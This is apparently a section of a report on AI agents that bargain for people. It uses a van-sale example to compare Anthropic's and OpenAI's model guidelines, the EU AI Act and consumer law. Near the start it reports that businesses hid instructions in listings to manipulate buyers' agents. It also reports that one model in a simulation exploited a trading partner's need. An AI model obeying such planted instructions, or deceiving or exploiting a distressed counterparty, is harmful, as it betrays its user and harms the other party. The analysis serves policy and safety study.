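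When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Customers did worse with an ordinary text search. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

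Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Businesses that hid instructions in their descriptions often received all the payments from customers using GPT-4o or two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic. These models are about a year old or more, so the figures are a poor guide to the best current agents, but they are more relevant to people whose agents run on older or cheaper models.

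Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, which leaves businesses little reason to improve their prices or quality.

If the van seller's agent behaved like this, it would take whichever offer came first, so ten independent buyers would be worth no more to her than one. Her chance of a fair price would be 20% instead of 89%. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers for a few hours and then showing them together with equal prominence. Bansal and colleagues did not test this rule, but it would remove the reward for speed and give people time to reconsider. The rule would not help if all ten buyers used the same model, because their offers would all be versions of the same one.

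## The written rules that apply to bargaining agents

Lawmakers, or the few developers whose models run most of the agents, are the natural choice to set a rule that everyone would like but nobody will follow alone. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, and in 2026 regulators in the UK and the EU turned their attention to agents that buy things for people. Most of these rules protect the person who uses the agent. They give the other party much less protection, and hardly any of it concerns the price.

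### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the character and values the company tries to train into its general-purpose models. It addresses negotiation directly by distinguishing the people whose instructions a model should give weight to from those whose interests it should consider.

Claude should give weight to the *instructions* of its "principals", a word Anthropic uses more broadly than usual to cover itself, the companies that build products on Claude (which it calls operators) and users. Claude should give weight to the *interests* of a wider group that includes third parties in a conversation. It therefore takes instructions only from the van buyer's side, but should still consider the seller's interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario" without representing that party's interests.

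If the seller also has an agent, Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, and may become suspicious if it turns hostile. Claude should also treat instructions in the other agent's messages as information. If that agent writes "state your client's limit before we continue," Claude learns what the other side wants but has no duty to comply.

The honesty requirement is the clearest part of this. In its plain meaning, it forbids the invented recall notice. It also forbids the message that £7,000 is the most the client will pay, though the American lawyers' rule would ordinarily allow that message. Claude fairly clearly need not argue the seller's case, but the requirement to be "considerate" is much harder to apply.

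### The price of being considerate

An agent could be considerate only in its manner. It could write politely, leave its offer open overnight and suggest that the seller ring another dealer, and still pay her £3,200. Or it could take her situation into account when deciding what to offer.

The second reading fits better with the idea that her interests have weight, since a merely polite agent gives them none. But it doesn't determine a price, because agents that all give her interests some weight can pay different amounts. By the formula used earlier, an agent that makes one final offer in the distress version pays about £6,030 if it gives the seller's gain a weight of 1%, £7,000 at 25%, and £9,000 at 50%.

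Other parts of the document support different answers. Anthropic ranks ethical conduct above helpfulness, so an instruction to press the seller for a lower price does not settle whether Claude should do it. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview", and it regards excessive caution as a real drawback. The buyer's purview covers his budget but not the seller's eviction. Anthropic also tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Asking would often be the best response here, since a buyer who asked for a cheap van has not said whether he would pay £500 more to save someone's home.

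Anthropic deliberately leaves such matters open because it thinks rigid rules fail in unforeseen situations. But it accepts that clear rules make more sense when mistakes could do serious harm, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Bargaining with a seller in distress arguably meets all three conditions. A mistake could contribute to her losing her home. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a trading partner's need as a chance to profit, which suggests that a model's judgement may not be robust enough here. And sellers have a reason to invent evictions if they learn that a sympathetic agent will pay more. A price floor for such sales therefore looks like a good candidate for a rule by Anthropic's own criteria.

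### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more hierarchical. It assigns every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The level at which a provider sets the £6,500 floor therefore determines how easily a buyer can remove it.

| Level of the floor | Could the buyer remove it? |
|---|---|
| Guideline | Yes, even without meaning to, since context alone can override a guideline |
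| User-level default | Yes, but only with an explicit instruction |
| Developer instruction | No, but the company that built the product could |
| System or root rule | No, and only OpenAI could change it |

OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. This works for a rule about swearing, which a user can override by asking the model to play a realistic pirate. But a floor that protects the other party would be weak at this level, because a model could treat "get me a van for as little as you can" as overriding it. The buyer would then have removed someone else's protection without knowing it existed. A company that builds a van-buying app on OpenAI's models can prevent this by making the floor a developer instruction.

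OpenAI reserves its root rules mostly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the hierarchy itself, and a harsh price for a van is none of these. The company also commits not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" through its models. If the local dealers used an OpenAI model to turn the seller away because of her ethnicity, that use would plausibly violate the commitment, but the buyer who pays her £6,000 excludes nobody. It is less clear whether an agent manipulates a desperate seller by offering £3,200, since it has only made an offer. A false deadline or feigned sympathy would be a much stronger case of manipulation.

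OpenAI also tells its models to take extra care with actions whose side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Closing a sale can be another such action. Robb could not take back his address once Muse, Meta's agent, had sent it to a stranger.

Under OpenAI's rules, text from a web page or another program has no authority by default. This protects the buyer from hidden instructions in a seller's listing, much as Anthropic's rule does.

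### When the seller counts as the user

These documents can treat the same seller differently depending on how she reaches the agent. Suppose a dealer's website has a buying bot built on Claude, and the seller types her messages into it. Anthropic defines users by their role in the conversation, so the dealer is the operator and the seller is a user, which makes her one of Claude's principals. Claude should pay attention to her long-term wellbeing, and she has some entitlements that the dealer cannot override. If she instead exchanges messages with a Claude agent working for a private buyer, she is a third party, and Claude owes her honesty and consideration but does not have to serve her.

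This gives her more protection against a business than against a private buyer. That may be sensible, but it fits bargaining poorly, because the bot is supposed to help the seller while getting the van cheaply for the dealer. OpenAI recognises that a user's goals may not align with the developer's, and gives developer instructions priority. But that priority doesn't settle what the bot may do with a remark about bailiffs from a seller who thinks it is there to help her.

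### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The written law closest to the distress version is Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of the following hold:

1. The system exploits a vulnerability of a person or a specific group.
2. The vulnerability is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
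3. The objective or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
4. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

If the distress sale took place in the EU, the second condition would probably hold. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty as an example, and under the European Commission's guidelines, temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness can count. The seller in the injustice version may qualify too, because the preamble also mentions ethnic minorities.

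The third condition is harder to meet. A seller who accepts £3,200 because her only other offer is £3,000 has responded sensibly to her options, and the agent has not obviously distorted anything. There would be a stronger case that the condition was met if the agent had told her the offer expired in ten minutes and she had therefore sold without ringing anyone else.

The non-worseness claim is relevant again to the fourth condition, because whether the seller suffers harm depends on what the sale is compared with. She is £200 better off than with no deal, and by that comparison has suffered no harm, but she is £3,300 worse off than with a sale at £6,500 and may lose her home. The ban does not specify which comparison to use. If a court compares the sale with no sale, the article will not cover most exploitation of the kind that puzzles philosophers, in which the victim gains. It would still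 cover an agent that talked a seller out of a better offer elsewhere.

A loss of £1,500 is probably not significant harm to the well-off seller in the injustice version, so the ban is unlikely to help her.

The article almost certainly doesn't cover a man buying a van for himself, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. It does cover his provider, which put the agent on the market. A provider that knows its agents press sellers who mention debt therefore faces more legal risk under this article than any of its customers do.

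### Rules that protect the agent's own user

Regulators have so far concentrated on whether people can trust their own agents. In October 2026, four UK regulators published a joint statement through the DRCF that explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and creates no new offence. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, businesses should consider how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them and how they give it permission. They should also consider how to disclose commercial interests behind the agent's recommendations, who is responsible for mistakes, and how consumers can put things right. This guidance would have helped Robb, but it doesn't cover how an agent should treat a seller in trouble.

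The regulators also want to influence products before release. Their November letter to ministers, the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), sets out what they expect of firms. Firms should approach regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and reassess the product whenever it changes, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). The same article reports that Meta amended its consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the data protection regulator. So regulators can change an agent without a new statute, and in principle they could also ask how it treats counterparties.

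The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act is more specific. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, highlights Article 26, which covers software that concludes contracts for consumers. When a consumer first used such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a price above some maximum), or none.

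If the provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting he had chosen. William Fry describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. The rule would apply to the agent in Riedl and Desai's example that bought the $450 item instead of the $425 one. A subscription-funded agent could still buy without confirmation if the consumer's setting allowed it.

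In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has circulated a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which has a similar aim. The Act would give agents fiduciary duties to consumers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). It would also require platforms with at least 50 million American customers to let people bring agents of their own choice. Like other proposals for a duty of loyalty, the Act would do little for the van seller.

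Six banks have also proposed voluntary principles: ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. The five principles are transparency, security, privacy and data, freedom of choice, and interoperability, according to the Greek news site Infocom. They cover payments from consumers to merchants, so they don't apply to someone selling a van privately. The banks also considered merchants' interests, and want whoever introduced an error to be responsible for the loss, so that a shop does not have to refund every purchase an agent made by mistake.

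Two of the banks' ideas could still help her. One is that an agent should disclose whom it acts for, which would at least tell her that it is not a neutral adviser. The other is that agents should keep auditable records, which could later show that the buyer's agent had read about the bailiffs before it offered £3,200.

### What the counterparty can rely on

Data protection law gives the counterparty her strongest protection, because it covers people whether or not they are anyone's customer. Malcolm (2026), writing for the UK's data protection regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*, notes that an agent may gain access to a third party's personal information, and expects firms to reduce the risk of harm to the wider public as well as to users. Legal 500's article on Muse gives the example of an agent with inbox access, which may process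 data about correspondents who have never used the service. The van seller is in the same position, so a provider should be able to explain why its agent needs her bailiffs' letter and what happens to the letter afterwards.

This limits what the provider does with her information, but it doesn't set a price. The regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, which could usefully cover whether a provider may use a stranger's debts to calculate how little she will accept.

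Consumer law helps a counterparty who is dealing with a business. Under the CMA's guidance for firms, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even when another company supplied the agent. The agent must not mislead customers through what it tells them or what it leaves out. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA mentions vulnerable customers only once in the guidance, where it tells firms to correct a faulty agent especially quickly if it deals with such customers.

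EU law is more precise about vulnerability. Under the directive on unfair commercial practices, a court deciding whether a trader behaved aggressively must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This test is close to a trigger condition, but it does not cover a consumer who is desperate but thinking clearly.

The Digital Fairness Act would largely carry these rules over. If a practice mainly affects a particularly vulnerable group, courts would judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group, provided the trader could have foreseen the vulnerability. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this includes vulnerability due to personal circumstances, which could well cover an eviction. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would also prohibit profiling-based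 pricing that is reasonably likely to harm people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be vulnerable. This would bar a shop's agent from charging a customer more because it had worked out that they were desperate.

### A private seller and a private buyer

None of these consumer rules applies to the van sale, because they govern how traders treat consumers, and both the buyer and the seller are private individuals. The provider is a trader, but only the buyer is its customer.

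Treating an agent's acts as its user's acts widens this gap. William Fry see that premise in the Digital Fairness Act, and find a comparable one in a recent American appeal ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held that, under a computer misuse law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. This helps users by making it harder for a shop to shut their agents out. But it also means that when the agent offers £3,200, a private individual has made the offer, and consumer law does not regulate his conduct.

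Lawmakers drew the line where they did because a trader usually knows the market, has bargained many times before and can draft the terms in advance, whereas two private individuals have roughly equal bargaining power. An AI agent undermines that assumption because it gives a private buyer many of a trader's advantages but few of a trader's duties.

Extending a trader's duties to everyone who uses an agent would be excessive, since someone buying one van should not have to master the law on commercial practices. It would be more reasonable to give the provider a few duties towards counterparties, such as not deceiving them and not profiting from distress that its agent has detected, because the provider designs the agent's behaviour and can spread the cost over all its customers. A marketplace might already have duties to a seller who is one of its users. When Meta's agent buys through Facebook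 Marketplace, Meta has a relationship with both sides, though regulators have yet to specify what duties this creates.

### The van sales under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to a private buyer whose agent has told no lies and made no threats. The buyer pays £7,500 in the ordinary version, £3,200 in the distress version and £6,000 in the injustice version. "Permitted" means only that the rule does not forbid the sale. The contract doctrines of duress and unconscionability could still apply.

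| Rule | Mainly protects | Ordinary | Distress | Injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | User, with some protection for the counterparty | Permitted | Undecided | Undecided |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | User, and anyone at risk of serious harm | Permitted | Undecided | Undecided |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Vulnerable people on either side | Permitted | Undecided | Probably permitted |
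| UK joint statement | User | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consumer law (UK and EU) | Consumers who deal with a trader | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | User, and consumers who deal with a trader | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Six banks' principles | User and merchants | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

No rule clearly forbids any of the three sales, although the £3,200 price was exploitative by a wide margin under all three of the philosophers' standards. In the injustice version, British equality law probably forbids the dealers from refusing the seller because of her ethnicity, but no rule in the table mentions a buyer who gains from other people's discrimination.

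Two changes to the facts would alter the results. If the agent invented a recall to get the price down, it would breach Claude's constitution in all three versions. If a van dealer were the buyer, UK consumer law could apply, because it can cover traders who buy from consumers as well as those who sell to them. The dealer would then be responsible for any misleading message its agent sent, and the £3,200 sale would move from permitted to undecided, even though the seller's need and the price were unchanged.
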